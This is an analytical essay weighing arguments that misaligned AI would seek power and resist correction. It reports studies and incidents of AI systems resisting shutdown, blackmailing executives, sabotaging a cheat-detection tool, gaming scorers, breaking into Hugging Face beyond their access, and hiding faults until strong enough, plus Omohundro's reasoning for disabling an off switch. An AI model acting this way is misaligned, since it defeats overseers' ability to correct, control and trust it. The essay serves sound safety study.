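Engineers could add conditions to a machine's goals. Hibbard, whose proposal for machines that value human happiness had started the argument about smiling faces, drew up several in 2006. His machine would score a dead person as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. It would average happiness across people, so it would have no reason to change the size of the population just to raise a total. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness and model what makes each person happy over the long term. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging the deck chairs. That was unkind, since each condition does block a real failure, but Hibbard could only block the failures he had thought of, and a machine more inventive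 than its designer might find others.

The example assumes that the machine takes a short phrase as its final goal. Today's language models don't treat instructions this way, and one asked to "make people happy" would probably suggest something ordinary, such as a party. The problem now arises in training, where developers still need a measurable stand-in for what they want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and it withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other signals that had limited flattery. The model had learned to please people in the sense the ratings measured. Unlike the developers in the early story, OpenAI could see the fault and reverse it.

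### Designers do not draw goals at random

Engineers steer towards the goals they want, as they do when they design an aircraft. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that flight evolved even though very few genomes produce working wings. Caplan, at Econlib, found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would build them that way on purpose.

Bostrom accepted that designers could shape a superintelligence's goals, and he listed ways to predict what it would want. One is to ask what its designers intended, if they are competent enough to give it a lasting goal. Another is to ask whether it inherited its motives from a human template, by which he meant a detailed copy of a brain. A language model inherits from humans more loosely, by learning from an enormous body of their writing. Its starting point is still much closer to human concerns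 than a random string of digits would be.

Evolution is also the best-known example of a process that produced goals different from the one it selected for. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food for their own sake, rather than people whose final goal is to have descendants, because in the past those desires usually led to children and survival. *Value is Fragile* describes this as evolution turning means to reproduction into unconditional emotions. Contraception later let people satisfy their desire for sex without having children. Training could do something similar to a machine, because it strengthens whatever produces the right behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. The comparison is weak in one respect, because engineers can look at the results of training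 and correct them, which evolution never did.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, made a more precise objection in a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The orthogonality thesis says that ability and goals can vary independently in finished minds. It doesn't follow that engineers first make a machine capable and then give it goals separately. In machine learning, one process usually does both. If a robot built to tidy houses threw away passports along with the junk mail, its makers would say that it couldn't tidy yet and keep working until it could. Progress in ability would then also bring progress in goals. Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it but denied that it comes close to establishing a high risk.

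His argument works well for faults that show up in training, but less well for those that appear only later. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end. It had kept its ability in the new situation but pursued a different goal from the one the researchers intended. Nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from getting to the end. Researchers could easily fix this case by moving the coin during training, but only because they knew which difference mattered.

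### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on learned goals

Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about this problem by email in June 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on AI risk. Yudkowsky had supported his criticism of Hibbard with a story about the US Army that he admitted might be apocryphal. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

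Hibbard (2006) protested in his first email that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He also noted that he had changed his design in 2004. In the newer version, one part of the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward. Another part learns actions that make people happy by that standard. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's galaxy of tiny smileys a contradiction because it required a machine to be both brilliant and stupid.

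Yudkowsky (2006) replied that even a network as big as a galaxy, trained on the army's photographs, could have learned to detect the weather instead of tanks just as readily. The result looks foolish only to someone who knows that the researchers wanted tanks. He added that a weak machine can't fill space with tiny smileys, so nobody gets the chance to correct it for trying. Once it is powerful enough to succeed, human frowns count for little against the vast number of smiling faces it can make.

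In the longest of the emails, he separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A machine can easily tell a smiley from a smiling person, because the two images differ. But it can't work out from the images alone that the smiley belongs in the "bad example" pile. That information has to come from its earlier training or its design. Hibbard (2006) accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was a better description of what he needed. He argued that this was achievable because people agree so widely about such cases, and that a machine rewarded for matching the human consensus would learn it, as children do.

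Later developments in AI support Hibbard on this narrower question. Language models have learned, mostly from human writing, how people distinguish a person from a picture of one, along with many subtler distinctions. Yudkowsky's other objection is harder to dismiss. A machine rewarded for human agreement may pursue the signs of agreement instead, and he imagined tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" A machine might correctly classify those speakers as worthless to humans and still build them, if its training had given it the goal of producing that sound.

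### Barnett's argument from language models

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used the success of language models to challenge the early texts directly in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, published on LessWrong in October 2023. He observed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually acted on what people meant by a request.

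Barnett understood the early texts to mean that a large part of the difficulty of alignment was producing something that people can consult and that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as a thoughtful person would. GPT-4 seemed to have come close to doing this, so he thought the MIRI writers should regard alignment as easier than they once had. He did not accuse Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that a model that can describe good behaviour must want to behave well.

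In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that makes a specified outcome more likely, and a user whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The user asks for her to be far from the building, so the gas main explodes and throws her body out. Yudkowsky concluded that no short wish is safe, because a safe one would have to include everything else the user cares about. A language model that compared the possible outcomes would reject the explosion at once, and nobody had to write out a complete list of human values to give it that ability.

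Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Barnett had mistaken the problem. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into a machine's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions about the world. A system could predict exactly which outcomes people would call good and use that knowledge for some other purpose, as a con artist does when he predicts what a victim will trust.

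Yudkowsky's early writing supports his claim that he expected a superintelligence to understand what people meant. In his emails to Hibbard, he agreed that it could tell smileys from smiles, and his 2008 chapter warned against taking comfort in the thought that the AI will know what we meant. He told Hibbard that the machine "is not given the code, to look it over and hand it back" if something is wrong. It runs on whatever goal the code or the training produced. Bostrom's story of an AI that hides its plans to put electrodes in its sponsor's brain also makes sense only if the AI understands that the sponsor would object.

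But the record also supports Barnett's own claim. In 2013, MIRI proposed that a machine should work out what people would want by studying them, instead of following a list of good ideas. Yudkowsky listed this among problems so basic that "we can't describe how to do these things using infinite computing power". Language models now do a rough version of the first part, inferring what people want from what they have said and written. Developers even use such models to score the behaviour of other models during training. The complexity of human values is now a much weaker reason than it once was to think that engineers would have nothing adequate to aim at.

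Barnett's argument leaves two difficulties. A judge that is reliable in ordinary cases may be unreliable in strange ones, and a powerful machine pursuing a high score would look for cases where the judge is wrong. Even with a good judge, engineers still have to make the machine's goals match what the judge approves of.

### What training actually instils

A few experiments from 2025 test fairly directly whether training instils the intended goals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a hidden security flaw. The examples covered only programming and never mentioned ethics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and machines. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers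 about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

A control experiment helps explain the result. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy showed almost no misalignment elsewhere, so the code alone does not explain the misalignment. The original model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code that it was, roughly, the sort of assistant that secretly harms its users.

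This supports P3, because the researchers taught the model one narrow habit and its character changed more generally, which they had not expected. It also counts against one part of the early argument, since the model moved towards a recognisable human idea of a villain rather than a bizarre goal such as counting sand. This happened because different kinds of bad conduct are linked in what the model had learned from human writing, as are different kinds of good conduct, so training in good conduct might spread as well.

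*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, gives some support for that hope. The researchers looked inside models that had changed in this way and found a pattern of activity that corresponded to a "toxic persona". The strength of this pattern helped predict whether a model would misbehave, which gave engineers a warning sign that did not depend on the model's answers. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour. The early writers had mostly assumed that a wrong goal would be difficult to find and change. The study doesn't test that assumption in the case that worried them most, because these models were not trying to resist the retraining.

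Betley and colleagues chose the harmful examples on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether similar misalignment could start by accident in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the test records a pass. They then trained it on real programming tasks, previously used by the company, that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also worsened in areas unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in about 12 per cent of attempts.

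The researchers then applied the usual remedy, training the model on conversations in which people preferred helpful and harmless replies. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. This is the pattern Yudkowsky described to Hibbard, in which correction works in the situations that training covers and fails outside them. More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared, apparently because training no longer linked cheating with being a bad actor in general.

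Together with the performance of ordinary assistants, these experiments suggest that the random-draw argument poorly describes how machines get their goals, since developers usually get behavior close to what they intended. But the experiments also make P3 more credible than Garfinkel's robot example would suggest, because a model can become better at a task while its conduct elsewhere gets worse. The repairs worked on models whose faults the researchers already knew about and could measure. For a machine more capable than its makers, P3 depends on whether they could still find the fault, which experiments on 2025 models cannot settle.

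## Why most goals would give a system reason to seek resources and resist correction

P4 is the premise that almost any mismatched goal gives a machine reason to take resources and resist correction. A wrong goal does harm only through what a machine does to achieve it. A machine that misjudged people's taste in music could annoy them for years without endangering anyone, but if P4 is true, even a mistake that trivial could lead to conflict. The early writers derived P4 from a general account of how a rational agent chooses what to do.

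### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers took special care, a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other people's machines, and gather resources regardless of who got hurt.

The argument assumes that the robot has a utility function and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome, given the action × utility of that outcome)

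Suppose a robot scores one point per game and expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on. There is a one-in-ten chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight, so it can expect 900 games if it does nothing. Disabling the switch would take as long as five games, leaving 995. The robot therefore disables the switch, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this logic.

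The same calculation can favour obedience. If the owner has a one-in-five chance of catching the robot at the switch and would then scrap it, tampering yields only 796 games on average, so the robot leaves the switch alone while those odds hold. Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to, follows from the same reasoning.

Omohundro derived other drives in the same way. The chess robot has reason to improve its algorithm, since a better one would improve every later game. It has reason to acquire more computing power and energy, which would also help it play. It also has reason to resist if its owner tries to make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

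Real machines might not maximize expected utility, but Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that any other way of choosing wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. He expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws before a rival exploited them. Bostrom thought the pressure to remove them was weaker, because an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by holding some inconsistent beliefs.

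Even a perfectly consistent machine could have a harmless goal. For example, a robot that gave its highest score to obeying its owner would have no reason to disable the switch. Omohundro (2007) allowed for this in *The Basic AI Drives*, where he defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim therefore concerns what happens if designers don't counteract the drives, and doesn't address how hard counteracting them would be.

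*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. The power switch isn't on the board, so no amount of computing power would lead Deep Blue to protect it. This is true of Deep Blue, and it shows that great skill alone doesn't produce these drives. A machine must also be able to predict what will happen to its task if someone turns it off. A language model that reads its user's email and runs commands on a computer can often predict this.

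### Bostrom's list and its exceptions

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling any urge to do so. He instead described five instrumental goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue, and he noted exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work |
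| Keeping its final goals | A future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones | Others will deal only with an agent that truly values keeping promises |
| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | A trustworthy expert is available |
| Better technology | The same materials produce more | Development costs more than it saves |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to collect |

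Bostrom thought that for software, which can copy itself and change bodies, keeping the same goals was a more basic aim than survival. In the Singularity Institute's 2010 brief, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. A machine with good goals would protect those goals in the same way, so Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted to get the goals right from the start.

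A machine might change its own goals in exceptional cases where the change serves its present goals. It might delete part of its goals to save memory if it never expected to use that part, or adopt a genuine desire for revenge to deter attackers. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's site, adds that a very poor machine might accept a marketer's payment to start promoting the marketer's products. These exceptions don't help an owner who wants to make a correction that conflicts with the machine's present goals.

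Bostrom argued that even a machine with a modest goal could have reason to use more than modest resources. His example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but the agent never stops if using resources has no downside for it and it has no other use for them.

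The example depends on resources being free. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 per cent chance of error, each check cuts that chance tenfold, and each check uses resources worth a millionth of the value of success. The agent then stops after four checks. A small penalty for using resources can therefore stop an agent with a limited goal from using ever more of them, provided that designers can make the machine account for the losses that matter to people.

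Sharadin pointed out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, then even checking for the thousandth time that the goal has been met promotes it, though that doesn't settle how much reason the agent has to do it.

### Indifference, not malice

The 2010 brief's warning about indifference follows from this reasoning. If a powerful machine's goal gives no weight to human life, the machine will take the resources people need to survive, without any hostility toward them, whenever that serves its goal better than leaving those resources alone.

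People could also interfere with the machine's goal by switching it off or building a rival. Bostrom described a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperates with people as long as cooperation is the best way to get more digits. If it predicted that destroying humanity would yield more digits, it would stop cooperating at once.

The argument is weaker if the machine cares about people even slightly. Societies drain marshes to build on them, but they also set aside nature reserves, because many people care a little about wildlife and the reserves are fairly cheap.

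Whether a little concern for people is enough to protect them depends on the machine's other goals. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at one point and humanity's survival at 10²⁴ points. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so turning it into one-gram paperclips would score thousands of times more than sparing humanity. This is true however many paperclips the machine already has. If each extra paperclip were worth less than the last, the same concern for people could easily outweigh the value of making more. P4 is therefore most threatening when a machine's goal is open-ended and further success never becomes less valuable.

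### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, stated the idea mathematically. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do on average from that state across many possible sets of rewards. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many aims.

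In a simple example, an agent has two possible actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a corridor with three rooms, and it can stay in any one of them forever. The agent cares only about its average reward over the long run, so only the place where it ends up matters. Each of the four endings has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown three times in four. With 999 rooms, it would avoid shutdown 999 times in 1,000.

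The corridor also offers more power. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the reward for shutdown averages 0.5, while the reward for the best of three rooms averages 0.75.

The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in six of these, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that care about long-run average reward. Roughly, if one group of endings contains a copy of another, at least as many assignments favour the larger group as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of endings available. Most possible rewards therefore favour staying alive, even if they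 are unrelated to the game's usual score.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent in the example cared only about its next step, it would choose shutdown half the time and the corridor half the time. Seeking power can also require a longer route. Turner and colleagues described a case in which one path keeps three endings open and a more direct path leads to only two of them. The optimal policy takes the direct path two-thirds of the time, although it gives the agent less power.

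The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite environment it can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained policies are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to hold more widely but didn't prove it.

The theorem also counts every assignment of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. A developer who wants a machine to accept shutdown will try to reward it for doing so. Turner and colleagues recognised this but thought it might be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem can't show how a trained network will behave, because such a network needn't aim at reward. They conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

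Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, showed how much the result depends on the way the model divides up the world. He replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine possible endings and the corridor still has three, the agent goes to Dreamland three times in four under the same counting method.

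If that result were reliable, engineers could make machines safe by giving them access to a Dreamland. A sensible agent would more likely treat the nine endings as much the same, in which case the number of endings is a poor guide to what it would do. Dreamland is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it does not affect Omohundro's argument about a chess robot. The robot has reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because it plays no chess in either.

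### How much random goals have in common

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He found that such an agent would tend to keep the same desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and also to leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

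The tendencies are weak because every possible set of desires has an opposite that ranks outcomes in reverse, as wanting as few computers as possible reverses wanting as many as possible. If both are equally likely, a random agent is no more likely to prefer a complete plan for acquiring computers than a complete plan for destroying them. Plans that begin by gaining power might still have an advantage because there are more of them, but they also leave more to chance, which counts against them. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which effect would be larger in a case another commenter had proposed.

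Bales and colleagues replied that Gallow's negative results depend on treating a machine's desires as a random sample of all possible desires. Gallow had challenged critics to say which probabilities they would use instead. One answer is to consider the goals that developers have reason to give machines. Finding new drugs, winning customers and proving theorems are all easier with money and computers, so resource-seeking could be much more common among useful goals than among all possible goals. But anyone who gives this answer now needs to know something about a machine's goals to predict its behaviour. They must also consider the training that comes with useful goals, which usually discourages theft and sabotage.

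Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he thought the claim might predict little, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a navy is more useful than a patent for blockading an island, but less useful for selling a drug. Tarsney thought the claim was more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that much power would help with almost any goal.

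### From a reason to a catastrophe

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can want some power without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Like the shoppers who pay although they have a reason not to, he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without wiping out every competitor. For P4 to support the catastrophic conclusion, its defenders must show that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to end human control permanently. Thorstad argued that neither the leading informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows this.

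Thorstad argued that a misaligned machine could still have a decent person's scruples, because misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a machine would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or have some other goal that could grow important enough to outweigh that concern, as with the paperclips above. He saw no evidence that known training errors produce misalignment that severe. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and explained why.

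Anthropic's 2025 experiment on cheating showed that a machine's refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own.

Thorstad's argument about how agents acquire values is stronger. A person who sees an old woman waiting to cross the road could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to become a criminal, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and neither does training a machine.

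Thorstad shows that P4 can't support the argument without P3. Because power is useful, many machines would have some reason to seek it, but how far they would go depends on their other goals and on how much they care about people. He doesn't show that training will reliably make machines care enough.

### Tools and services instead of agents

Another way to avoid the danger is to build machines that don't pursue goals in the world. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", using Google Maps as his example. Google Maps finds a good route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car or try to stop the driver from ignoring its advice. He thought a much more powerful system could work the same way, by finding good plans and explaining them to people, who then decide what to do.

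In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler extended this idea to an economy of AI services. One service might translate, another design circuits, and others check the results or develop better services. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, although no single system would have a long-term goal covering all of it. Each would work on a limited task with limited time and resources, so it would gain little by taking over anything else.

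Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that a tool that searches through plans still needs a standard for ranking them. If the standard is wrong, the tool might recommend a plan whose dangers no human reader can spot. This is a real difficulty, but it differs from the one in P4 because a tool that gives bad advice has no reason to stop its owner from turning it off.

The more serious reply is that developers have an economic reason to build agents. A route planner leaves the driving to its user, while an agent can do the whole job, work all night and react faster than any supervisor. Bales and colleagues reported Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are well suited to complex tasks, so developers might build them on purpose. Training might also produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody planned, because it helps with the task. Auto-GPT was an early deliberate attempt to build such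 a system. It gave a language model internet access and let it carry out a series of steps towards an objective.

Karnofsky and Drexler were right that useful machines needn't be agents, but developers have since made agents central to their business. Drexler's advice about limits still applies, because a company can restrict an agent's task, time and access. But these restrictions also make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that must ask permission before every step loses much of the speed that made it worth buying.

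### Tests of shutdown resistance and goal conflict

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions told them not to. The rate of interference reached 97 per cent in some cases but varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

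Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told the models clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. The models had probably resisted in order to complete the task, rather than from a separate drive to survive.

That explanation fits Omohundro's argument, since his chess robot also protects itself only so that it can keep playing. But one clearer instruction would not change the behavior of a robot whose only goal was chess. These models seem to have weighed the task against their instructions, which makes them much easier to correct than the agents in the early texts.

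In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested more harmful behaviour. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them access to company email. The models learned that they were going to be replaced, that their assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction, or both. Some blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents. In one scenario with both pressures, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The harmful behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, which suggests that the models used blackmail as a means to an end and had no general tendency towards it.

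The researchers designed these scenarios so that harm was one of the few ways for a model to achieve its goal, and they put the compromising information in plain view. The rates therefore don't measure how often models would behave this way in ordinary offices. The models may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. But in a separate version of the test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that the situation was a test, which is evidence against the idea that it was only acting out a story.

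In September 2026, The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a full simulation, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results are weak evidence about the public version. They show that a more capable model can be more likely to exceed its instructions, but an attack during a task is not evidence of a lasting desire for power.

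### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The most important evidence from outside a simulation is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

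METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. Knowing how a scorer works helps with almost any scored task, so this is a good example of an instrumental goal. The agents also cooperated and gained access to computers that their task didn't entitle them to use, as we would expect from P4. Unlike the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, the break-in affected a real company, and no researcher had designed the situation to produce it.

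METR's explanation doesn't involve fear of shutdown or an attempt to gain lasting control. The agents' task was hacking, so they were already trying to do things like break into computers. About 500 of them didn't join, which suggests that even very similar agents in the same test won't always choose the same means.

The agents' interest in the scorer may also be a habit from training, which repeatedly rewards models for high scores. Omohundro had similarly warned that a chess robot whose goal is to increase its win counter could do so without playing chess. An agent that cares only about its score on one test has little reason to keep its access to other computers after the test ends, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal would have a strong reason to.

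## How speed turns misalignment into a threat to survival

OpenAI stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, then investigated what they had done and paused some of its training. A wrong goal that people can still correct is an engineering fault. For a wrong goal to threaten survival, something must prevent people from correcting it in time. In the early texts, the usual obstacle is that machines would improve too quickly.

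Fast growth supports the conclusion in four ways. It can put one system far ahead of all others, leave no chance to learn from mistakes, outrun safety research, and favour careless projects over careful ones. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, written at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, Adamczewski traced the first two to the assumption in *Superintelligence* that superintelligence is likely to emerge through a discontinuous jump in one system's capabilities rather than through gradual progress.

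### What a six-month lead is worth

Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one agent or group override all opposition. In his 2015 post for MIRI, Soares used a stamp-collecting machine to explain why such a lead would change a machine's behaviour. At first the machine would earn money and buy stamps, because trade would bring it more than theft. A selfish agent trades only while that remains true. If the machine became able to turn any matter into stamps, it would no longer have a reason to pay for them, and it might take the matter from people as readily as from dirt or money.

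How easily a project could gain such a lead depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose the capabilities of two projects follow the same exponential path, with one project six months ahead.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead | Lead needed for a 64-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64-fold | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 2 years |
| 2 years | 1.2-fold | 12 years |

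With a doubling time of two years, the leader is only 19 per cent more capable than its rival, and it would have to stay ahead for twelve years to gain the advantage that it gains in six months in the fastest case. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete, was doubling roughly every four months, as in the middle row, although this length is not a measure of power.

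Growth is smooth in all three rows. Adamczewski puts slightly too much weight on a discontinuous jump, because smooth growth can also move one project far ahead if it is fast enough.

Even a project whose machines did 64 times as much research as its rivals' might not have a decisive advantage. It would still have to turn the results into weapons, money or influence, and doubling research every month would not make factories and armies grow as fast. Its opponents might meanwhile copy its work or cut off its electricity.

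If growth is slow, the leading machine has many near equals that could resist it, which removes the simplest argument for P5, the premise that a machine could overcome human opposition. But a commenter on Adamczewski's summary pointed out that the gap between the leading machine and the next-best one determines only whether a single machine can dominate the world. Machines in general could still displace people, because that depends on the gap between machines and people, which could become just as large in a slow takeoff as in a fast one.

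### Mistakes that nobody gets to correct

Engineers learn a great deal from failure. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause, and manufacturers change the design. Suppose AI developers need three months to notice a fault, trace it and retrain the system. By the time the repair is ready, the newest system is only 9 per cent more capable than the one that failed if capability doubles every two years, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. A system that much more capable may have faults of its own or be able to prevent the repair.

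Speed matters even more if a system hides its faults. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to defy its makers. Adamczewski argued that this danger also depends on a jump in capability. If capability rises gradually, systems should start attempting deception while they are still bad at it. Their makers would catch some of them and learn what to look for.

In a written discussion with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress might give no such warning. He agreed that a machine able to conceal its actions completely would have a predecessor able to conceal 95 per cent of their meaning, though perhaps only two hours earlier. But the predecessor would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing. Behaviour could therefore change suddenly once the machine became confident of success, even if ability had risen smoothly. He also expected that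 developers would mostly be pleased to see a weaker system avoid whatever they disapproved of.

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the weaker system judges its own chances well. A system that overrates its ability will act too early and give its makers a warning. Developers run many copies of many systems, so some will probably misjudge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted before they could escape notice, and the company detected the break-in and disclosed it within days. The incident shows that warnings can happen, but not that every dangerous system would give one, because a system that was waiting would look the same as a safe one.

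Slow growth makes it possible to correct misaligned systems, but the danger remains if the technical problem is very hard or governments cannot agree. The commenter who distinguished the two gaps doubted that early detection would be enough, because a visible fault may be hard to fix and a faulty system may be "aligned enough" to be useful in the meantime. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research, others speed it up because they believe smarter systems will help with safety, and an accident eventually wipes out humanity. That commenter was confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough.

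### Safety research and careless rivals

P6 is the premise that researchers will not solve the technical problem in time. Basic research often takes a long time, as Yudkowsky noted in MIRI's 2013 list of theses. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in weeks, researchers will have to rely almost entirely on what they worked out beforehand, when they had only weaker machines to study.

Slow growth gives researchers more time and lets them experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do much harm. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post, adds that each generation of AI might help make the next one safe, and gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. A large jump between generations would make this harder, because the older system would be further behind the one it was helping to check.

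Speed alone need not be fatal if machines do the safety research too. If machines made all AI research ten times faster, safety research could keep pace with capabilities research. But people may still have to check the safety work, because they can't simply trust a machine's assurance that its successor is harmless, whereas developers can often measure a gain in capability with an automatic test. Safety research could therefore fall behind even if machines were equally good at both, and it would fall behind faster in a quick takeoff.

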